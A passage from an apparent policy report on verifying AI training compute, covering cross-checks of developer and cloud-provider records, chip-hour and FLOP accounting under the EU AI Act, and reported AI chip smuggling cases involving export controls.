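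It would be even better to compare the accounts of two companies. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which made this possible for many of its deals. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, a financial newsletter, compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts had filed with the US securities regulator that year. It found 18 relationships, counting an investment and a cloud contract with the same company as two:

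| Who names the other party | Relationships |
|---|---|
| Both companies | 4 |
| Only Anthropic | 8 |
| Only the other company | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

Of the four companies in the first row, only Amazon names Anthropic in its latest regular report to investors. Broadcom's quarterly report refers to "our customer" and SpaceX's to "Customer B". Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentions a deal with "a private company".

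These gaps don't suggest that anyone lied, because companies mainly have to tell investors what matters to their own business, and a contract can matter much more to one side than to the other. Anthropic's commitment to Google comes to about $16.5 billion a year, only around 4% of Alphabet's revenue. Anthropic has also committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, but its prospectus doesn't name Akamai. Akamai's filing names Anthropic because the contract's annual value is about 39% of Akamai's yearly revenue.

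The two sides can also disagree honestly about the same asset. On 30 September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors expected some gap because the holder and the issuer measure value differently, but could not explain a gap of $15.7 billion. Figures in the same unit for the same date can therefore differ by 12%, though bills should be easier to compare than estimates of the value of a private company's debt.

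OpenAI, the biggest buyer, is harder to check. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI, almost half of the total, but OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so investors can see only what its suppliers disclose. Anthropic has published contracts, but Rijo found large parts of them blacked out, including prices and units of capacity. A regulator with the power to demand the full contracts could see those figures.

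Financial accounts may be most useful for finding suppliers that a regulator doesn't know about. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the suppliers a regulator knew about had billed only $7 billion in total, it could ask where the other $3 billion or so went. To hide a whole data centre, a developer would also have to hide the payments from its auditors. Accounts are much less useful for checking compute hours or training runs, because auditors check money. Quarterly accounts also usually haven't had a full audit.

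### Compute with no outside counterparty

All these checks need two companies. The five largest owners of AI compute increased their share of the world's total from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They rent some of it to developers, which creates an invoice, and use the rest for their own models and products, such as search and advertising. Epoch AI can't tell which use is largest. Meta had no cloud division when Epoch AI described the market in early 2026, so it presumably used nearly all of its compute itself.

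Google also designs most of its own chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that around three-quarters of this comes from its own chips, called TPUs. So Google both designed and owns the chips that provide roughly 19% of that compute. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips, though Epoch AI says Meta and Microsoft make far fewer.

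A company that designs its own chips can still have an outside supplier. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100s. A regulator could compare Broadcom's shipments with Google's inventory, much as it could compare NVIDIA's with Microsoft's. Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), and those sales would have a separate buyer.

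Once the chips are in Google's data centres, no other company can confirm how many hours DeepMind used them. Reports from Google's cloud customers would help to set an upper limit. If a data centre could supply 7.2 million hours and outside customers confirmed renting 5 million, DeepMind and the rest of Google could have used at most 2.2 million there. The customers' reports can't show how Google divided the remaining hours between training a model and running its search engine.

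### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Many of the largest suppliers now also invest in the companies that use their chips. NVIDIA spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. It also had $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds and $118 billion of credit guarantees, of which $105 billion was for a single data-centre project in Ohio that will use its equipment. Its holdings in other companies totalled $109.7 billion (webindia123, 2026, *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles*).

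Cloud providers have invested too. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under a March 2026 agreement that could provide up to $20 billion more, according to Zinner. Amazon bought about $5 billion in April and may add up to $15 billion. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Some of the money returns to the investors. Lee (2026) writes in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* that Microsoft reportedly provided much of its $13 billion investment in OpenAI as cloud credits, which it booked as revenue when OpenAI used them.

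A provider's stake in a developer makes collusion easier because it gives the provider more reason to help, even though it doesn't increase their combined gain. Suppose the provider in the payoff example owns 12% of the developer, which is Amazon's agreed cap on its stake in Anthropic. Its share of the developer's $20 million gain is $2.4 million, which raises the provider's own gain from $5 million to $7.4 million, while the combined gain stays at $25 million.

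The stake also means that Amazon could lose money by reporting honestly on a customer. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September. If Amazon's report exposed a violation and Anthropic lost 5% of its value, Amazon would lose about $12 billion, slightly more than the average $11 billion a year that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon would lose the same amount if somebody else exposed the violation, so it has a reason to stop Anthropic from misreporting. But if it finds out too late to do that, it has a reason to keep quiet.

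Amazon has limited power to stop it. The shares held by Anthropic's "strategic business partners" generally carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

These investments can also create useful records. Amazon's additional money becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets compute capacity milestones, so the two companies must agree on how much capacity there is. A regulator could ask for those figures. Lee also proposes that cloud providers disclose what share of their cloud revenue comes from companies they have invested in or lent to. That would help a regulator judge which matching reports to trust less.

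### What large suppliers have to lose

Amazon, Google and Microsoft may still refuse to lie for a developer. The informer argument for large employers applies to them, since each has many employees who could notice false billing records and only one has to talk. They would also risk far more than one customer's business. By Cape Fear Advisors' estimates, Anthropic's yearly commitments equal 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 4.1% of Alphabet's. It would make little sense for any of them to risk a criminal investigation of the whole company to protect that revenue, although Amazon's large stake in Anthropic complicates the comparison. US opioid distributors, including some very large companies, also reported their shipments for years without gaining anything by it.

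Smaller suppliers have much more reason to give in. Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue and about 23 times the revenue of Nscale, a young data-centre company. A company like Nscale might not survive without its biggest customer, and it probably has fewer employees who would know if it filed a false report.

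## Can chips, cloud hours and training compute be reconciled?

A regulator can reconcile chips with cloud hours fairly closely, but converting hours into training compute introduces errors large enough to hide a model that the EU would regulate. With VAT, both firms record the same sum from one invoice. For compute, the seller counts chips, the cloud provider counts hours and the law is written in terms of FLOP, so someone has to convert the figures before comparing them.

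### From chips to hours to FLOP

Training compute can be calculated by multiplying the number of accelerators by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, and the European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula.

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 accelerators for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and averages 40% of that peak.

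| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to hours | 100,000 × 90 × 24 | 216 million accelerator-hours |
| FLOP per accelerator-hour | 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 | 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Hours to FLOP | 216 million × 1.44 × 10^18 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The first step needs only a count of the chips and a calendar. The second needs the utilisation, which the provider may not know.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take about 6.9 million hours, or 3.2% of the cluster's time. If the regulator ignored gaps of up to 5% between the two companies' reports, the developer could leave 10.8 million hours unreported, enough for a run of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold run would take an even smaller share of a larger fleet's time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These could supply almost 3.8 billion hours in 90 days, and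 a threshold run would need less than 0.2% of them.

If the true utilisation is 30%, a threshold run takes 9.3 million hours, or 4.3% of the total, and the whole cluster performs only 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which the developer honestly declares. A regulator that still assumes 40% would expect 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and see an apparent gap of nearly 8 × 10^25, enough for almost eight threshold runs.

A dishonest developer could produce the same reports. If its actual utilisation is 40%, it can finish the declared 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 162 million hours and use the other 54 million for undeclared runs. When the regulator asks about the gap, the developer can claim that its utilisation was 30%.

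### Why honest figures differ

Utilisation is the biggest source of error. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and how well engineers have tuned the software. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for training language models. Even within that range, the cluster's 216 million hours could represent anywhere from 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

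A developer can avoid the utilisation problem by calculating its compute from the model's design. Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the model processes some data, and in the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust the model's parameters. For each token (a word or part of a word), the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. This gives a simple formula:

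Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The chips may do more than six operations per parameter per token, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the count rises by a third, to eight. The European Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out. Hardware counters may therefore show 53% utilization while the developer's calculation gives 40%, and both figures are correct because only the first includes recomputation.

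The peak speed can be wrong too. An H100 works roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations the same in every format. A provider that assumes the wrong format will therefore be off by a factor of about two. If a chip runs 16-bit training and 8-bit inference at the same time, utilisation readings can't separate them. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the smallest format in such cases, which may overstate the total.

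Hardware failures reduce utilisation less than their frequency suggests. A cluster of 100,000 chips has one about every half hour, or more than 4,300 in 90 days. When Meta trained Llama 3, failures occurred roughly every three hours, and the estimated loss of utilisation was about 1%. Reserved chips that sit idle can cause a much larger gap between cloud hours and training compute, because the provider bills for them anyway.

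The Commission's 30% margin for error allows for these problems, so a developer could honestly report 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that reached the 10^25 threshold. For a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the permitted error is about nine times the threshold.

### What counts as training

Even with perfect measurements, companies would need to agree on which work to count. The Commission counts compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data (training data produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used for all 100. But it can leave out evaluations, exploratory research and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs it uses to train the new one (distillation).

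Erben and colleagues would count mainly the computation that directly changes the final model's parameters. They would leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data, because developers can reuse the data for other models and auditors would struggle to trace its origin. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation as part of training.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count much more broadly, including everything a project spends on the way to the final system, such as teacher models and abandoned branches of training. They would exempt open resources from elsewhere and work done only to reduce risks to society. They argue that under narrower rules, developers would move work into whatever category is excluded. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted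 $6 million budget left out the training of R1, the stronger DeepSeek model from which it was partly distilled.

The table divides the cluster's 216 million hours among hypothetical uses and applies each rule.

| Use | Hours, millions | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 100 | Count | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data | 20 | Count | Leave out | Count |
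| Training a teacher model | 40 | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Abandoned branches | 30 | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 6 | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Idle | 20 | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| **Hours counted** | **216** | **120** | **100** | **190** |
| **FLOP at 40% utilisation** | | **1.7 × 10^26** | **1.4 × 10^26** | **2.7 × 10^26** |

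The highest total is almost twice the lowest, although nobody has lied and the cloud bill is the same.

Combining models can create a much bigger difference. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into a "mixture of experts", a single model that uses only some of its components for each piece of text. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total appears to be 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They recognised that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, but had seen no evidence that it would become common.

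The broad rule is the best of the three for cross-checking because it leaves the fewest hours uncounted. But basic research may help several models, and Casper and colleagues accept that assigning it to one of them will sometimes require judgement. The exemption for safety work could also invite abuse. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it's often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

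The European Commission has settled the question for its own enforcement through guidelines, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What cloud providers can see

Cloud providers can measure some of what the formula needs without reading their customers' data. Heim and colleagues sorted the information by how deeply a provider has to look to get it.

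| Information | What it helps to show | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware rented and hours billed | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether chips were busy and working together | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Utilisation and number of operations | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
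| Code, training data and settings | What the customer trained | Providers normally can't see it |

A provider can use the first row to calculate what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, by multiplying the rented hours by peak speed and an assumed utilisation. With the second and third rows, it can replace that assumption with measurements. Both totals are only upper limits on the compute used for a single training run, because some of the operations may have served another purpose.

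The compute provisioning audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose use the same approach. The provider would compile its allocation and billing logs, calculate each customer's FLOP and report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. If it couldn't measure utilisation, it could use a default value. The FLOP figure would then be the billed hours multiplied by a constant, so it would add no evidence beyond the hours themselves.

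Avellar and Grunewald designed these audits to enforce possible limits on how much compute foreign providers sell to certain customers. A default utilisation figure may be good enough for that, since the limit could assume the same figure. It is much less suitable for deciding whether one model passed 10^25 FLOP. They rate the audits "medium" in effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated company could still evade them, but this rating is their own judgement, not a test result.

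To link a customer's total to a training run, the provider has to work out what kind of job the chips were doing. In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, software used readings of the chips' activity to identify which of ten model designs a job was running, with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in practice, because researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator.

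The task has probably become harder since 2024, when Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy with little outside traffic. Erben and colleagues point out that newer training methods use a lot of inference-style computation, such as having a model generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the best ones. Generating synthetic data is also inference, but the Commission counts it as training if the data stay private. A provider might therefore correctly report that a cluster was running inference without knowing whether those hours belong in the training total.

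### Accounting for all the hours

Compute accounting checks whether the declared work accounts for the available hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running parts of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the jobs are genuine.

An inspector still has to estimate how many hours the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, and each can be tried on the 100,000-chip cluster.

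The inspector could assume that the developer worked efficiently, at the 50% utilisation that Baker and colleagues say is already common in training. The declared 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP should then take 173 million hours. The developer used 216 million because it achieved only 40%, so 43 million hours, or 20% of the total, would appear unaccounted for. If the inspector assumes a lower utilisation to avoid this false alarm, an efficient developer can hide a run in the hours it saves. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of the best achievable utilisation and helping slower developers to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

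An inspector can also estimate the number of operations from power use. This avoids assuming a utilisation, but the estimate includes recomputation. If the developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 4.1 × 10^26 operations and the developer declares 3.1 × 10^26, which leaves a quarter of the chips' operations unexplained. An inspector who always allowed for full recomputation would let a developer that didn't need it hide extra work equal to a third of what it declared.

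Power is also hard to convert into operations, because the same energy can do different amounts of work. Suppose one server could have done either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer could claim that each server ran its 100-operation job when it ran the 200-operation one, declaring 200 operations in total after doing 400. Baker and colleagues would counter this by accepting only combinations of jobs and servers that use the servers efficiently.

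The third method compares the pattern of power use and data traffic with what the declared job should produce. A developer might defeat it by squeezing the job into fewer hours while keeping the same pattern, and Baker and colleagues think this needs more research.

Developers could also exaggerate their declared work, making it appear to account for more computing hours than it took, by listing the same job twice or submitting code padded with unnecessary calculations that they never ran. Duplicates are fairly easy to find, but Baker and colleagues think padded code would be harder to catch. Inspectors therefore have to check for declarations that are too high as well as too low.

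Because of these weaknesses, Baker and colleagues don't rely on accounting alone. They propose six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept traffic between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation, but the technical ones need substantial research first, and developers could probably evade them until that research is done. The study covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A training run at the EU threshold is at the lower end of that range, occupying about 3,200 of the cluster's chips for 90 days.

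### Declared and undeclared runs

The EU could start with simpler checks. For a training run that a developer has declared, Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two estimates of the compute used, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design. When developers publish enough information, the two usually agree within a factor of two. A difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of a violation.

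Comparing the two estimates would expose careless underreporting, but both come from the developer. A developer that wants to report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 2 × 10^25 can understate the hours in one calculation and the training tokens in the other. Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison wouldn't catch deliberate fraud. They suggest that regulators also estimate the hours from energy use or get them from cloud providers.

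The Commission would have trouble compelling many providers to answer, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers for records to prove they complied. An honest developer just below the threshold would then want the provider's record, somewhat as a VAT-paying firm wants an invoice. But a dishonest developer wouldn't ask for one, so the scheme would help only if the Commission treated a missing record as a reason to investigate.

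Undeclared runs are harder because the regulator has no figure to check. Erben and colleagues suggest identifying the customers and owners of large clusters and checking whether they have released models in the EU without notifying the Commission. They also propose estimating a model's training compute from its performance. A model's errors tend to fall predictably as training compute rises, so an unusually capable model with a low declared figure would look suspicious. This evidence doesn't depend on the developer's or provider's records, but it is weak because better training methods can produce more capable models from less compute.

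### Which unit to match

The regulator should compare the accelerator-hours that cloud providers and developers report, separately for each type of chip and each cluster. The provider and the developer each already record hours for billing, and the regulator can compare the two reports without assuming a utilisation rate or deciding what counts as training.

The other units have bigger drawbacks at this link in the chain:

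- **Chips** are the right unit between a chip seller and a cloud provider, but they don't show how long a developer used them.
- **FLOP** is the unit in the law, but a provider often has to guess the utilisation, and two honest companies can differ by a factor of two.
- **Money** is easy to audit, but the price of an hour varies with the contract. Casper and colleagues would use a cost threshold alongside the compute threshold for this sort of cross-check. Erben and colleagues warn that compute gets cheaper every year and that companies may disagree about which costs to include.

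A regulator can also use chip-hours to rule out a company without estimating utilisation. Even if H100s ran at their full 8-bit speed throughout, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.4 million H100-hours. A developer that had access to fewer hours than that, across all its providers and its own chips, can't have passed the threshold. A developer that had more may not have passed it either, but the regulator can identify it for questioning.

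The two reports would have to agree to within about 0.6% to rule out a hidden threshold run on the 100,000-chip cluster. That is demanding, but companies that check their bills should notice a difference of 1.4 million hours, which would cost $3.5 million at $2.50 an hour. For OpenAI's whole fleet, the reports would have to agree to within 0.04%, so the regulator should compare clusters, not company totals.

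The developer's report would still include FLOP, to explain the hours. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised account that gives the purpose, calculation and assumptions for each development activity. If the account also covered inference and idle time, its hours would have to add up to the provider's total. A developer could still list a training run as inference, but that would put a specific false entry on record, which the regulator could check against the provider's readings for those chips.

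Both companies should also report billed and active hours separately. In the example of 5 million and 7.2 million hours, two honest companies would each report 7.2 million billed hours and 5 million active hours. The regulator could then ask for the power readings. Chips draw much less power when idle, so 2.2 million hours of training would be hard to pass off as idle time.

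## How have AI chips escaped the existing paper trail?

In most known cases, AI chips apparently reached China because the seller's and buyer's papers listed the same wrong destination. Export control is the only part of the compute chain where determined people have already tried to defeat the records. Few cases have reached a verdict, so many details are still allegations.

On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang also maintained NVIDIA had complied with the export rules.

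### How many chips

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would be about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, within a range of 1% to 40%. They extrapolated from cases in the press, so the result depends on how many cases reporters missed and how truthful their sources were. They also write that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips, which sounds more confident than their range allows.

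Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, though they call this data patchy and probably unreliable. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but several sellers may have advertised the same chips, or chips they didn't have.

Prices offer a clue to how often smugglers get caught. Suppose a smuggler loses a whole shipment with probability q and faces no other penalty. To break even, it has to raise the price by:

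q ÷ (1 − q)

A smuggler with a 10% chance of losing a shipment must charge 11% more to break even, and one with a one-in-three chance must charge 50% more. Press reports suggest that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the US. If that's right, smugglers expected to lose very few shipments.

The table pairs each way around the rules with its closest tax counterpart.

| Route | Closest tax fraud | Who could contradict the papers? |
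|---|---|---|
| A real company poses as the end user | Ghost or flying invoice | Landlord, power supplier or lender |
| A front company buys chips and passes them on | Missing trader | Customs, or the next owner |
| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips | None that fits well | Company register, or the parent's accounts |
| A developer spreads work over several cloud providers | Splitting invoices below a threshold | The other providers |

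### The wrong end user

The largest US prosecution concerns servers built by Super Micro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of them between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that a Super Micro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker directed the purchases, helped prepare false papers naming the company as the end user, and conspired to send servers on to China.

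At least $510 million of servers allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Grunewald and Fist mention a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips, enough to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in a month.

In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team went to check that the buyer still had its servers. The team recorded 2,107 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say they were non-working replicas. The conspirators allegedly relabelled some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025.

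The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027, and the Taiwan manager is still at large. The company isn't a defendant, according to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

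The false end-user papers resemble Pakistan's flying invoices, in which a supplier delivers real goods to one customer and writes another's name on the invoice. They are less like the invoices that ghost firms sell, because a ghost firm's goods don't exist, while here the servers and the payment were real and only the user was false. The motives differ because someone who buys a flying invoice wants only the invoice, while the Chinese customers wanted the servers and needed the papers only to get them.

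A second report from the buyer wouldn't have exposed the scheme, because the buyer would presumably have reported that it still had every server, which would have matched Super Micro's report. Even if the buyer had been a validated data centre, checking its inventory reports against the exporter's filings would have shown no mismatch.

A report from someone outside the deal might have done better. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 2,107 of them would need about 21 megawatts. The power supplier or landlord would know that a warehouse full of replicas used far less. The buyer could have said that the servers were in storage, but that explanation would not have stayed plausible for very long, because servers lose value quickly and few companies would leave so many switched off.

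Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should test whether machines work and check the labels for signs of tampering. They still rate on-site inspections "high" in effectiveness, and document checks "low" because anyone can forge a document.

### Front companies

Other cases involve a company that looks like an ordinary customer but buys for someone else. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a firm that had never completed a property deal, bought chips bound for China. Comparing the order with the firm's line of business could have made a seller suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald propose such checks but give them a low rating too.

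The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges another attempt, in which three people tried to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, NVIDIA said that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us", which doesn't rule out their getting some elsewhere.

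Grunewald and Fist report that Singapore has arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. In November 2026, Singapore also charged an executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain NVIDIA chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. It isn't clear whether the cases are connected. If the servers were diverted, the suppliers' records would probably stop at the sale. The useful second report would be a customs declaration made when the servers left the buyer's country, or an inventory from the place where they ended up.

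Import records can show whether a customer keeps receiving chips after its supplier says it has cut the customer off. US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer, of diverting chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. NVIDIA chief Jensen Huang testified that the company became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let NVIDIA staff inspect some boxed servers during a site visit, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). NVIDIA put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found large imports after NVIDIA said it had cut Megaspeed off.

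NVIDIA sells many chips through server makers, so it could stop dealing with Megaspeed while Megaspeed kept buying NVIDIA chips from others. Import records exposed that gap, but they couldn't show that the chips went on to China. Malaysia is now investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware. Malaysian export records would be much better evidence of diversion than import records.

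Sellers have limited reason to look for these gaps. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after resale unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. These companies must investigate warning signs and can't deliberately avoid relevant information, but Grunewald and Fist argue that the law still encourages them to do only the minimum, partly because BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge. Pakistan's tax authority, by contrast, made buyers prove that suspicious invoices were genuine.

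Front companies and missing traders both leave a convincing sale on the books. A state can stop a missing trader from stealing tax by not letting the trader collect it, but a front company wants the chip, which the seller has to hand over to complete the sale. The state also has no refund to refuse. Ecuador could still collect tax from ghost firms' clients years later, but BIS is unlikely to get a server back from Shanghai by sending a letter. A chip regulator therefore needs its second report before the shipment leaves, or very soon afterwards.

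### A serial number in a loan document

In one case, two separate records did expose an apparent diversion. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 of NVIDIA's restricted Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. Bloomberg had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents, and the server maker Gigabyte traced them to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

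Gigabyte said the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that it didn't know how it got there. The company requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. It also says it shipped the racks under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). The paperwork may therefore have looked proper when the servers left.

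The second report came from Chinese financing records, which listed a Blackwell rack as security for a $14 million loan. This gave the borrower a reason to describe the rack accurately.

Loan records that list equipment without serial numbers prove much less. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes central-bank records of up to 764 servers and computing modules that companies linked to Megaspeed's former controller used to raise money. Reuters says the records don't establish that any of the chips were banned. One entry lists 1,024 processors with a combined speed of 989 petaFLOP per second, or just under 10^15 operations per second each. Both the H100 and the H800, a version of it that NVIDIA could legally sell in China until late 2023, run at about that speed.

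Serial numbers are the biggest advantage chips have over invoices. A ghost firm can issue unlimited invoices, but a smuggler can't make a working Blackwell chip, and the few companies that build these machines number them before any buyer is involved. The nearest VAT equivalent is the encrypted code on Chinese invoices, which proved only that somebody had issued the invoice. A serial number can prove that a particular machine is in a particular room, provided an inspector reads it from the machine itself and not from a label, which can be copied.

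The match also came about a year after Gigabyte shipped the equipment. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) notes that serial numbers often help only after the fact. Journalists found the discrepancy, and Gigabyte said at the end of November that US officials hadn't contacted the company. BIS might have struggled to find the discrepancy alone. According to Grunewald and Fist, the agency had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations in China.

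### Subsidiaries that buy in their own name

A Chinese company may not need a false document if it has a subsidiary abroad. BIS said in guidance published in May 2026 that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company based in China, or with a parent based there, wherever the buyer is located. BIS said this had been the rule since November 2023. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, explains that the rule had come into doubt a year earlier, when the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce a broader Biden-era rule on global chip exports.

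One anonymous source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through this gap in about a year. That estimate shouldn't be added to the 140,000 smuggled chips, because it covers a later period and many of the chips may have stayed in countries such as Malaysia, where the subsidiaries could use them. NVIDIA said the guidance didn't affect it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

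Every document in this case could be true, so none of the VAT frauds fits it well. The seller could report a sale to a Malaysian company, and that company could report the purchase, both with the right quantity, price and address. Matching the two reports would reveal no problem unless they also named the buyer's parent. That name could come from a company register or from the accounts of a listed parent, which normally include its subsidiaries. A determined buyer could still hide the link behind other owners.

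### Spreading work over several clouds

There seems to be no documented case of a developer splitting its work between cloud providers to stay below a legal threshold. That offers little reassurance, because nobody files the reports that splitting would avoid, so developers have little reason to do it.

BIS's November 2026 licence threshold of about 760 H100s for supplying Chinese companies could change this. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Each operator is below the threshold, but together the 7,000 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, more than twice the EU's threshold for a single model.

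Ecuadorian firms could split their false invoices in much the same way. Splitting an invoice takes almost no effort, but splitting a training run can slow it down, because the chips have to keep exchanging data. A provider might also notice the traffic between sites. Generating synthetic data, which can count towards the EU threshold, is much easier to split, since each site can work alone.

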